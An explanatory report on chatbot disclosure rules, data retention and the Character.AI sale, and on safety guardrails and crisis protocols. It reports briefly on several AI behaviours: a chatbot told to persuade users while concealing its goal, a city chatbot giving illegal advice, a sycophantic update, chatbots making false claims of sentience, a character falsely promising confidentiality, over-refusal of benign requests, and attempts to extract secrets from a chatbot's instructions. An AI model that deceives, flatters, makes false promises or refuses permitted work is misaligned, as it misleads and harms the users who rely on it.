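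The card comes much closer than an AI label to the disclosure that informed consent requires. It can cover emotional over-reliance, the safeguards against it and the risks that remain. But users still have to follow a link and read it, and people often accept online terms without reading them. IMDA does not ask operators to test whether users have understood the card. A parent or a journalist might find it more useful than the average user would, because they can compare several chatbots and hold an operator to what it has published.

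### Does an AI label make people more careful?

The European Commission says the duty to inform is meant to help people decide for themselves, avoid relying too much on AI and judge how far to trust it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a label has such an effect on people talking to a persuasive chatbot. They ran the experiment in the last week of July, just before Article 50 began to apply.

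The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the UK through an online panel. Each participant read one of 60 policy proposals and rated it on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The researchers told the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to persuade participants with facts and evidence and to conceal that this was its goal. Each participant then rated the policy again.

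The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The chatbot's server had no information about who was in which group, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the notice. Participants who saw a card had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds.

| Group | People | What they saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
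| AI label | 494 | A card before the chat and banners during it, identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | 497 | The same card with the chatbot's goal, method and main instructions added, and banners warning that it was "instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

The first two results look the same, but that alone would not show that the label had no effect. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. A "not significant" result may only mean that the study was too small or noisy to detect a real difference.

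An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a meaningful difference exists and checks whether the data rule it out. Before collecting any data, the researchers chose 3.7 points as the largest difference they would treat as practically unimportant. They then ran two tests, which ruled out an increase in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and a decrease of 3.7 points or more due to the label. Their statistical model, which allowed for differences between the policies, estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2.

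The margin of 3.7 points is fairly wide. It is nearly 30% of the shift in the group without a label, and some regulators would welcome a label that reduced persuasion by that much. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows that a reduction of more than about two points is unlikely, though a very small benefit remains possible.

The label probably did so little because it told people what they already knew. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who had seen no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group without a label even remembered seeing one. Participants did notice the real label, since 97.8% of those who saw only that label recalled it correctly.

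People who read the chatbot's instructions had not known its purpose beforehand. After reading them, they silently argued against the chatbot more and felt more manipulated, though not significantly angrier. They also rated it about five points colder than people who saw only the AI label, and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign behind it. Estimated persuasion was lower for all 60 policies.

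This result matters for ordinary products too. The message "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't tell a customer of the pharmacy chain that the chatbot has been instructed to recommend the chain's own brand, and Article 50 does not require the chain to reveal it. The guidelines do expect AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, to disclose who they are acting for. That would at least let people guess at the motive.

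The experiment has several limits:

- The notice about intent combined the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which of these made people more cautious.
- They tested one model with one strong persuasion prompt, on policies chosen because chatbots had already moved opinions about them.
- People saw the notice once, and it might lose its effect if they saw it every day.
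- Participants had to complete two rounds of messages. Outside a study, some might leave as soon as they saw either notice, which could be the most useful thing a label does.
- A notice about intent protects people only if the operator tells the truth, so the researchers want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

A smaller shift in opinion is also not always better for the user. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and a suspicious user may reject sound arguments along with weak ones. The researchers raise a related worry about governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public. The experiment supports the claim that revealing a chatbot's purpose makes people resist it more, but it did not measure whether their beliefs became more accurate.

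The results also don't show that AI labels are useless everywhere. The participants were typing into a chat window in an online study, where they would naturally expect an AI. Members of r/ChangeMyView had no such clue when the Zurich team's accounts argued with them, so a label would have told them something important. It might not have made the arguments less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study in which conversations changed minds about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. But a label would have let forum members refuse to take part, which alone is a good reason to require one wherever people might mistake a chatbot for a person.

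### The dispute over repeated reminders

The laws in New York and California require reminders after the first notice because their supporters think people will depend less on a companion if they are repeatedly told that it is not human. Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius dispute this in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue from existing research, so their paper does not settle what effect reminders have.

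*Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a summary from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, reports multiple studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know what their companions are. This is similar to the finding about labels. If users already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder does not correct a misunderstanding.

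The researchers also argue that reminders could do harm. They think people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or tell others. A reminder could therefore encourage someone to share more, and sharing secrets tends to deepen attachment. Reminders could also cause distress, since some users take comfort from a companion while feeling sad that it is artificial, and a lonely person may feel lonelier each time a notice brings this up. The researchers' most extreme fear is that telling someone their companion can't be reached in this reality could lead them to think of suicide as a way to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

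Several studies support the claim that attached users already know the facts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit with it. The claim that a reminder would make people confide more is less well supported. It is an inference, and a small experiment complicates it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote longer answers to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

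If that pattern holds more widely, stressing that a chatbot is artificial might make people share less. But the evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the conversations were short and about neutral topics. A person who has confided in the same companion every night for a year could react very differently. On suicide, one person's last message shows that the wish to join a chatbot can exist, but not that a reminder would cause it.

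The case for reminders is still reasonable despite most of these objections. Average results for people who know they are talking to an AI are weak evidence about people who don't know or who stop believing it. Young children, people with dementia and people developing a delusion may be a small share of users, but with a very large audience that is still a lot of people. Some chatbots also make the problem worse. The chat logs of people who said a chatbot had harmed them contained many false claims about its sentience or abilities. A notice from the operator at least contradicts such claims, although someone in psychosis may not believe it.

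California's reminder also tells minors to take a break. This part is meant to interrupt long sessions, and it can still do that when users already know they are talking to an AI. Its drawback is that it appears only every three hours. According to OpenAI, under 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for longer than that at a stretch. If companion apps are similar, the prompt reaches only the heaviest users, and only after they have spent three hours on the app.

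The two researchers do not want to abolish reminders. Laestadius calls it a research priority to find out when operators should and should not send them. The researchers expect a reminder to do less harm in a light conversation than in one where a user is seeking comfort for loneliness. That seems sensible, but a rule based only on hours applies equally to both conversations.

Until there is better evidence, the safest policy is probably a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks if they are talking to an AI. Where the law requires reminders, operators can word them kindly and pair them with a suggestion to rest or contact a friend. They could also randomly assign willing users to different wordings and compare distress, time spent chatting and contact with other people over several months. Counting dismissals would not be enough, because a person can dismiss a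 notice and still be hurt by it.

### When a warning replaces a repair: MyCity

Companies and governments often tell users both that they are talking to an AI and that it may be wrong. New York City relied on the warning about errors after its chatbot gave people illegal advice. The city launched the chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York.

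The city left the chatbot online and strengthened its disclaimers, telling users that the answers were not legal advice. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong and needed fixing, but defended keeping it online as a normal way to develop new technology.

This defence has some merit. Every language model makes mistakes, so an operator that waited for a perfect one would never launch a chatbot. Official rules are hard to find and read, so a small business owner without the chatbot might also get the law wrong. An operator that gives a general warning is also being honest that the chatbot may make errors nobody has discovered yet.

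The errors about tips and vouchers were already known, though. Warnings are suited to dangers that can't be removed, such as falling off a ladder. The city could have prevented these errors by blocking questions on the two subjects, or by answering them with a fixed link to the official rules, and kept the rest of the chatbot. Users would have lost very little.

The disclaimer was also hard to act on. A restaurant owner who asks about tips because she doesn't know the law can't spot a wrong answer. A warning to check elsewhere means she still has to find the answer herself, just after a fluent reply has made further searching seem unnecessary. If she always had to check, the chatbot would save her little time.

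Above all, the warning went to the wrong people. The person who reads the sticker on a ladder is usually the one who might fall, but a waiter who loses part of his tips has never seen the chatbot's disclaimer, and neither has a family that a landlord turns away. Even fully informed consent from the business owner could not cover harm to the waiter or the family, because she has no right to accept that risk for them.

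Better disclosure rules would not necessarily have prevented this. According to IMDA, a substantive disclosure could warn users that a chatbot can make factual errors and that they should verify important answers. MyCity could have met that standard while still giving illegal advice. To protect anyone, the warning would have had to be more specific, something like "This chatbot has given wrong answers about tips and housing vouchers." An operator that knew about those errors could instead stop the chatbot from answering those questions.

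## Consent to keeping and reusing conversations

An operator can reuse its log of a conversation in several ways, and it decides how much choice users have about each. Under an opt-in rule, it may use a conversation only if the user agrees first, while under an opt-out rule, it uses the conversation unless the user objects. For some uses it offers no choice, and users can refuse only by not using the chatbot.

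### What happens to a conversation after it ends

All three arrangements appear in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August. The policy covers people who use ChatGPT in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It does not cover conversations that OpenAI processes for business customers, so a customer of the pharmacy chain would have to read the chain's own policy.

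| Use | What OpenAI may do | The user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keep chats until the user deletes them, then remove them within 30 days, with some exceptions | Delete chats, or use a "temporary chat" that expires within 30 days |
| Memory | Carry details from one chat into later ones | Opt out, or delete single memories |
| Safety monitoring | Check chats for fraud, illegal activity and misuse | No opt-out described |
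| Training | Use chats to train its models | Opt out |
| Personalised advertising | Use past chats to choose ads for people on its Free and Go plans | Opt in |
| Sale or bankruptcy | Pass personal data to a new owner | No opt-out described |

If a European never changes the settings, past chats can therefore be used for training but not for ad targeting. Safety monitoring is the easiest use to defend without offering a choice, because people who meant to misuse the chatbot would be the first to opt out. This monitoring can involve people reading chats, as with the small team that searched ChatGPT messages for signs of danger.

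*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. The study relied on what the companies had published, which may differ from what they do.

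Operators' terms differ more in their details than in their default. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they declined. If they allowed training, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google told Gemini users in 2025 that it could keep chats selected for human review for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads to show people. It offered no opt-out, but initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Operators revise such terms often, so a choice a user made a year ago may no longer cover what happens to their chats.

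### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests. OpenAI relies on a contract when it uses a prompt to produce a reply, and on consent when it personalises ads. It cites legitimate interests for some of the ways it adapts the service to each user.

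Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. It also requires a clear action by the user. Leaving a default setting unchanged does not count, so an operator that trains on chats by default needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests.

To rely on legitimate interests, the operator must pass a three-step test. It must have a real and lawful aim, such as making the model more accurate. It must need the personal data for that aim, which is doubtful if chats with the names removed, or conversations with paid testers, would work as well. The users' interests must also not outweigh the operator's, which depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developers training AI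 models can in principle pass this test. Users keep a right to object, which an opt-out setting helps them exercise.

Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects, and these rules also complicate checks for bias. Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using such data. The operator must also meet a further condition, most obviously by getting explicit consent. This is difficult for a general assistant because sensitive chats are mixed with ordinary ones, and someone who asks for help with depression has revealed health data. An operator could try to filter these chats out of its training data, but the filter would miss some.

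People who never found the opt-out setting have not given permission for their chats to be used, even though there is a good reason to want the data. The best argument for an opt-out is that few people would opt in, and those who did might be unlike other users. A model trained on their chats could then serve everyone else worse.

### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Withdrawing consent stops future use of a user's chats but does not make earlier use unlawful. Deleting a chat from a database is fairly simple because the operator can find the record. Removing its influence from a trained model is harder, because training makes small changes to a very large number of numerical settings, and no identifiable group of them holds one person's chat. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the chat, which is extremely expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper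 ways to make a model "unlearn" data.

A chatbot trained on people's conversations may later reveal what they said. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, cite research in which targeted prompts made models reproduce sensitive training data. They also mention Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that allegedly leaked addresses and bank details from the private messages its makers had trained it on.

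OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise does not cover chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account for training. This separation protects the user's privacy, but OpenAI may then be unable to tell which chats came from that user. Opting out is therefore most useful before the first sensitive conversation, when a new user is least likely to have thought about it.

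### What users expect and what they do

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 adults in the US who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness.

The researchers also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had been asked or told. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgements on each scale.

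| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details not removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a statistically significant effect. People rated sharing with a hospital much like sharing with a big technology company, and sharing for AI research much like sharing for personalised advertising. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedure than about who receives the data, and care most about being asked in advance.

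The results support a weaker conclusion. Ratings fell when users were not informed, but were about as high when users were simply informed as when they were asked for consent. The results also do not show that the recipient is irrelevant. The estimate is uncertain enough that ratings for a technology company could differ from those for a hospital by about three points, which is not far below the effect of not informing users.

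All these effects are small. Even when a hospital had asked for consent and the chats were anonymised and stripped of identifying details, the model's estimate of appropriateness was only 41 out of 100. Without these three protections, it would be about 34. One possible reason is that participants were told users had been "asked for consent" but not whether they had agreed. Participants may also have disliked the idea of sharing chats at all. Either way, the survey gives operators little reason to think a consent notice would make people comfortable with sharing chats.

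People's stated views are also a poor guide to what they do during a task. Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT to summarise documents, search contracts and draft emails. They planted sensitive details, such as social security numbers, in the material and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. Each student did one session with the ordinary interface and a second in which a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain kinds of personal information. The panel offered to remove the details, replace them with fake ones or make them more general, and had shortcuts to the settings for training and memory.

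In the first session, eight of the ten computing students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody opened either setting. With the panel, eight anonymised at least some details and four opted out of training. The panel always came second, so practice may explain part of the change, and ten computing students handling invented data cannot represent the public. Still, nobody opted out until the setting appeared on the screen, which is a reason to doubt that users who keep a default have chosen it.

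The panel also had a drawback. Four students noticed or suspected sensitive details that it had not flagged, such as a bank account number, but did nothing to protect them. Another student stopped anonymising after opting out of training and turning off memory, because they trusted the company's promise not to train on the data. But opting out of training does not stop an operator from storing a chat, reviewing it or passing it to a new owner.

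### The sale of Character.AI

The bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, showed users how much a transfer clause can matter. The company filed on 12 October 2026 and put substantially all its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). These included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

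Users had accepted a privacy policy that allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The version in force dated from 1 July 2026, when the company was apparently already looking for a buyer. The policy also included the statement "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

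*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a chatbot character posing as a therapist, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Although a character's reply is not company policy, a worried user is more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy, and the operator is responsible for making sure that the answer is true.

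The policy's wording also affected the court case. US bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data after promising not to transfer it. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing data but not selling or transferring it. The company replied that its policy allowed the sale, so no ombudsman was required, though it would accept one in some circumstances (Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes both filings). The court ordered that an ombudsman be appointed to advise it on any sale of user data.

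On 16 November, the company filed a contract to sell the platform for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created three days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The seller's promises in the contract about privacy and user consent expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no such promises about what it would do afterwards.

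Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. They had several objections:

- The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.
- It could pass the chats to another owner without telling users, and nobody had publicly named its investors.
- Federal law requires verified parental permission before a company shares personal information about children under 13.
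- State law, they argued, barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats written by minors.

The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). An operator may need such scores to protect people in distress, but a buyer could use them to identify vulnerable people.

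Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI with a bid worth more than $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the winning bidder's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

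When a chatbot platform is sold, transferring old chats benefits someone who has talked to the same character every evening for a year, but this does not require transferring everyone's chats without asking. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that users should at least have to opt in. The new owner could ask people when they next log in, and delete the chats of those who refuse or never return. The platform might then sell for less, leaving less for its creditors. But users who left years ago gain nothing from the transfer, so their chats are the hardest to justify including.

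The company also promised not to give the buyer any accounts of under-18 users or data associated with them. This meets one of the states' main demands, but the buyer may still receive chats from children who gave a false date of birth. It may also receive chats that current adults wrote as minors, which the states had asked to protect. The buyer is also getting the company's AI models, and the promise does not mention any minors' chats used to train them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built those models. Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations in 2025, but that change could not remove what its models had already learned from them.

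## How safety guardrails are built

When Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations, it added a guardrail, a measure that limits what a chatbot says or does.

A guardrail targets a particular danger, and the operator can test whether it works. People sometimes call a content policy a guardrail, but a policy is a document setting out what a chatbot may and may not say, and it protects nobody until someone trains a model on it, builds it into a classifier or gives it to reviewers. A model's general good behaviour is not a guardrail either. A polite, well-informed model helps most users most of the time, but it can still agree with a delusion.

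Every guardrail misses something, so operators combine several. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's guardrails and some of the ways they have failed.

### Written policy and training

A written policy catches nothing by itself, but every other layer depends on it, so a gap in the policy usually becomes a gap in every layer. OpenAI's early work on crises focused on acute self-harm. The company later gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as playful and encouraged it by asking curious questions. Writing a good policy mainly takes experts' time, and even clinicians often disagree about the best reply.

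Developers build the policy into the model through training. They used to rely mostly on refusals, so a model either answered a request in full or declined it, depending on what the user seemed to want. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this approach was fragile. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two questions about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, both requiring the same technical details. The model answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the one that began "Tell me how".

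OpenAI's replacement, called safe completions, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. The training has two stages:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy. The model writes a full answer, a partial answer without the dangerous detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. A second model filters out unsafe examples. The new model then trains on the remaining requests and answers with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them.
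2. The new model writes replies to many requests. Automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The reward for a reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clearly unsafe reply. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview with advice on protecting a car might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. If the graders added the scores instead, the dangerous guide would earn 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

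Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. The first compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
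|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first comparison is better evidence about the method. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and roughly equal safety. Reviewers rated a third fewer replies as clearly unsafe. Automated grading found slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think these replies were less severe.

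All of this evidence comes from tests. The four categories of harm in the main experiments were illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. None covers suicidal users. Comforting someone in despair is a different task from withholding a detail from a would-be thief, so the results don't show that safe completions help people in distress.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a related approach, which keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering a constructive alternative.

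Training affects every reply and can handle wordings that nobody anticipated. But it is slow to change, and determined users can find ways around it.

### Operator instructions, classifiers and routing

An operator can add its own limits to the chatbot's standing instructions, such as the pharmacy chain's rule that prescription questions go to the pharmacist. These instructions cost almost nothing, take minutes to change and can cover risks specific to one product.

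A chatbot's standing instructions are also weak. After an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI withdrew it and adjusted the standing instructions of the version still in use. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such instructions affect replies less than further training does, and it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. Users can also try to talk a model out of its instructions. OpenAI tests for this by having a hostile user try to extract a secret from the instructions, and it reported that GPT-5's faster model had got worse on tests of this kind.

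Safety classifiers can catch harmful content that training and instructions fail to prevent, and an operator can adjust them without retraining the chatbot's model. They add some delay and expense, and they sometimes block harmless content or miss harmful content. OpenAI found that when ChatGPT showed users content it should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was.

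OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers", which monitor a model's internal calculations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Other systems detect patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. OpenAI estimates that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but admits that they also hinder some legitimate users.

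The operator can also route a conversation to a different model, as OpenAI does when it moves some users in acute distress to a reasoning model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says that OpenAI does this whichever model the user had chosen, and that reasoning models were harder to manipulate in the company's tests. Routing can improve the reply only if the system has detected the distress. The user may wait longer for an answer and loses the model they picked, which could upset someone attached to it.

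For cybersecurity, OpenAI does the opposite and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This makes sense because the danger comes largely from what the model can do. The same approach would be a poor fit for a suicidal user, since a weaker model may be worse at noticing risk and wording its replies.

### Limits on features, human review and incident response

Some guardrails remove the opportunity for harm. OpenAI blocks images of self-harm for everyone, and New York City could have blocked its MyCity chatbot from answering questions about tips. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the state's new child-protection laws include limits on chatbot sessions. Such guardrails don't need to detect who is in danger, but they don't prevent harms outside their scope, and people who used the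 feature safely lose it too.

Human reviewers are better than software at telling a threat from a line in a novel. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff examine flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. But reviewers see only what the software flags. They are also slow and expensive, and they have to read conversations that users believed were private.

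Incident response begins after the other layers have failed. The operator might withdraw an update, block a subject, contact the people affected and add the failure to its tests so that the next version does not repeat it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic update is an example. Incident response can deal with failures that nobody predicted, but usually only after someone has encountered them. It also depends on people reporting problems, which users who believe the chatbot's bad advice have no reason to do.

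### Setting the threshold

The operator sets the score at which a safety classifier triggers an action. Because suicide risk is rare, most flags will be wrong even if the classifier is good.

Suppose again that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, but that the classifier is more accurate than before. It catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It then finds 1,350 people at risk, misses 150, and wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct.

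OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases the system finds).

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The middle row of the table repeats the example above. The other two rows use invented error rates to show what might happen if the operator lowered or raised the threshold.

| Threshold | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
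|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. At the middle setting, there are about seven false alarms for each person at risk. If the chatbot responds by adding a helpline number to a kind reply, the person at risk might use it, and the other seven see a number they don't need. That does little harm, so even the low threshold could be worth using.

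Calling the police, by contrast, would send officers to the homes of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk. Some would be frightened, and many would never mention dark thoughts to a chatbot again. An unexpected visit could also make things worse for some of the 1,350 who were at risk. The high threshold doesn't solve this problem, because more than half of the visits would still be mistakes and 600 people at risk would get no response.

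An operator can therefore set several thresholds, with a low one for mild actions and a high one for drastic ones. It can also have people review flags before it acts on them. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases among the middle setting's flags and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 1,215 real cases and 499 false alarms would remain, so about 71% of the remaining flags would be correct.

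For a chatbot with 900 million weekly users, the same error rates would produce about ten million flags a week. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 40,000 full-time staff. A small team can review only the highest-scoring cases, so it will miss many people whose messages are less explicit.

Classifiers can do better in a narrower setting. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot for people with depression or anxiety. Its classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed with all 76. They also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none.

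Finding no missed sessions in 1,200 is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.25%, or around 18 missed sessions in the whole study. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts above a set level of severity, who matter most here, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. This is encouraging evidence from live use by a screened group, but a general assistant open to everyone has a harder task.

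### The steps of a crisis protocol

A crisis protocol sets out what a chatbot and its operator do when a user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm. The first step is to detect the risk, using either a classifier or the chatbot's own model. Direct statements are fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to detect indirect signs, such as a user saying that their family would be better off without them.

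OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and guide them towards help. In one of the company's examples, a user has the frightening delusion that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests slow breathing and other ways to calm down.

The next step is to refer the person to someone who can help. ChatGPT directs people to the 988 helpline in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. An operator that serves several countries has to keep these details correct for each one. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

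In the most serious cases, the operator may involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer in advance, who must accept the role. If the system later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. Trained reviewers then examine the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm and suggests checking in, but includes none of the chat.

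This design deals with much of the false-alarm problem. People who sign up chose this response while they were well enough to decide, a person checks each alert, and a mistaken message to a friend does much less harm than a mistaken visit from the police. An hour can still be too long in an emergency, so the chatbot must offer a helpline immediately.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature helps only people who have set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter found that ChatGPT had never told her or her editor about the feature, nor did it tell a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice version about Trusted Contact, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

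Experts in suicide prevention gave NPR mixed opinions of the feature. People who had experienced suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in her focus groups that they wanted a way to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to nominate anyone. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought ChatGPT should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

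Parents of teenagers with linked accounts may also receive alerts. In August 2025, OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It does notify the police of an imminent and credible threat to someone else. The distinction is reasonable because the potential victim of an attack has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

Finally, the operator should record what the system detected, how it replied, how long any review took and, if possible, what happened next. Without these records, the operator cannot find out where the protocol fails. The records are also some of the most sensitive data the operator holds, as the plan to sell Character.AI's risk scores showed, so it should store them separately and delete them when it no longer needs them.

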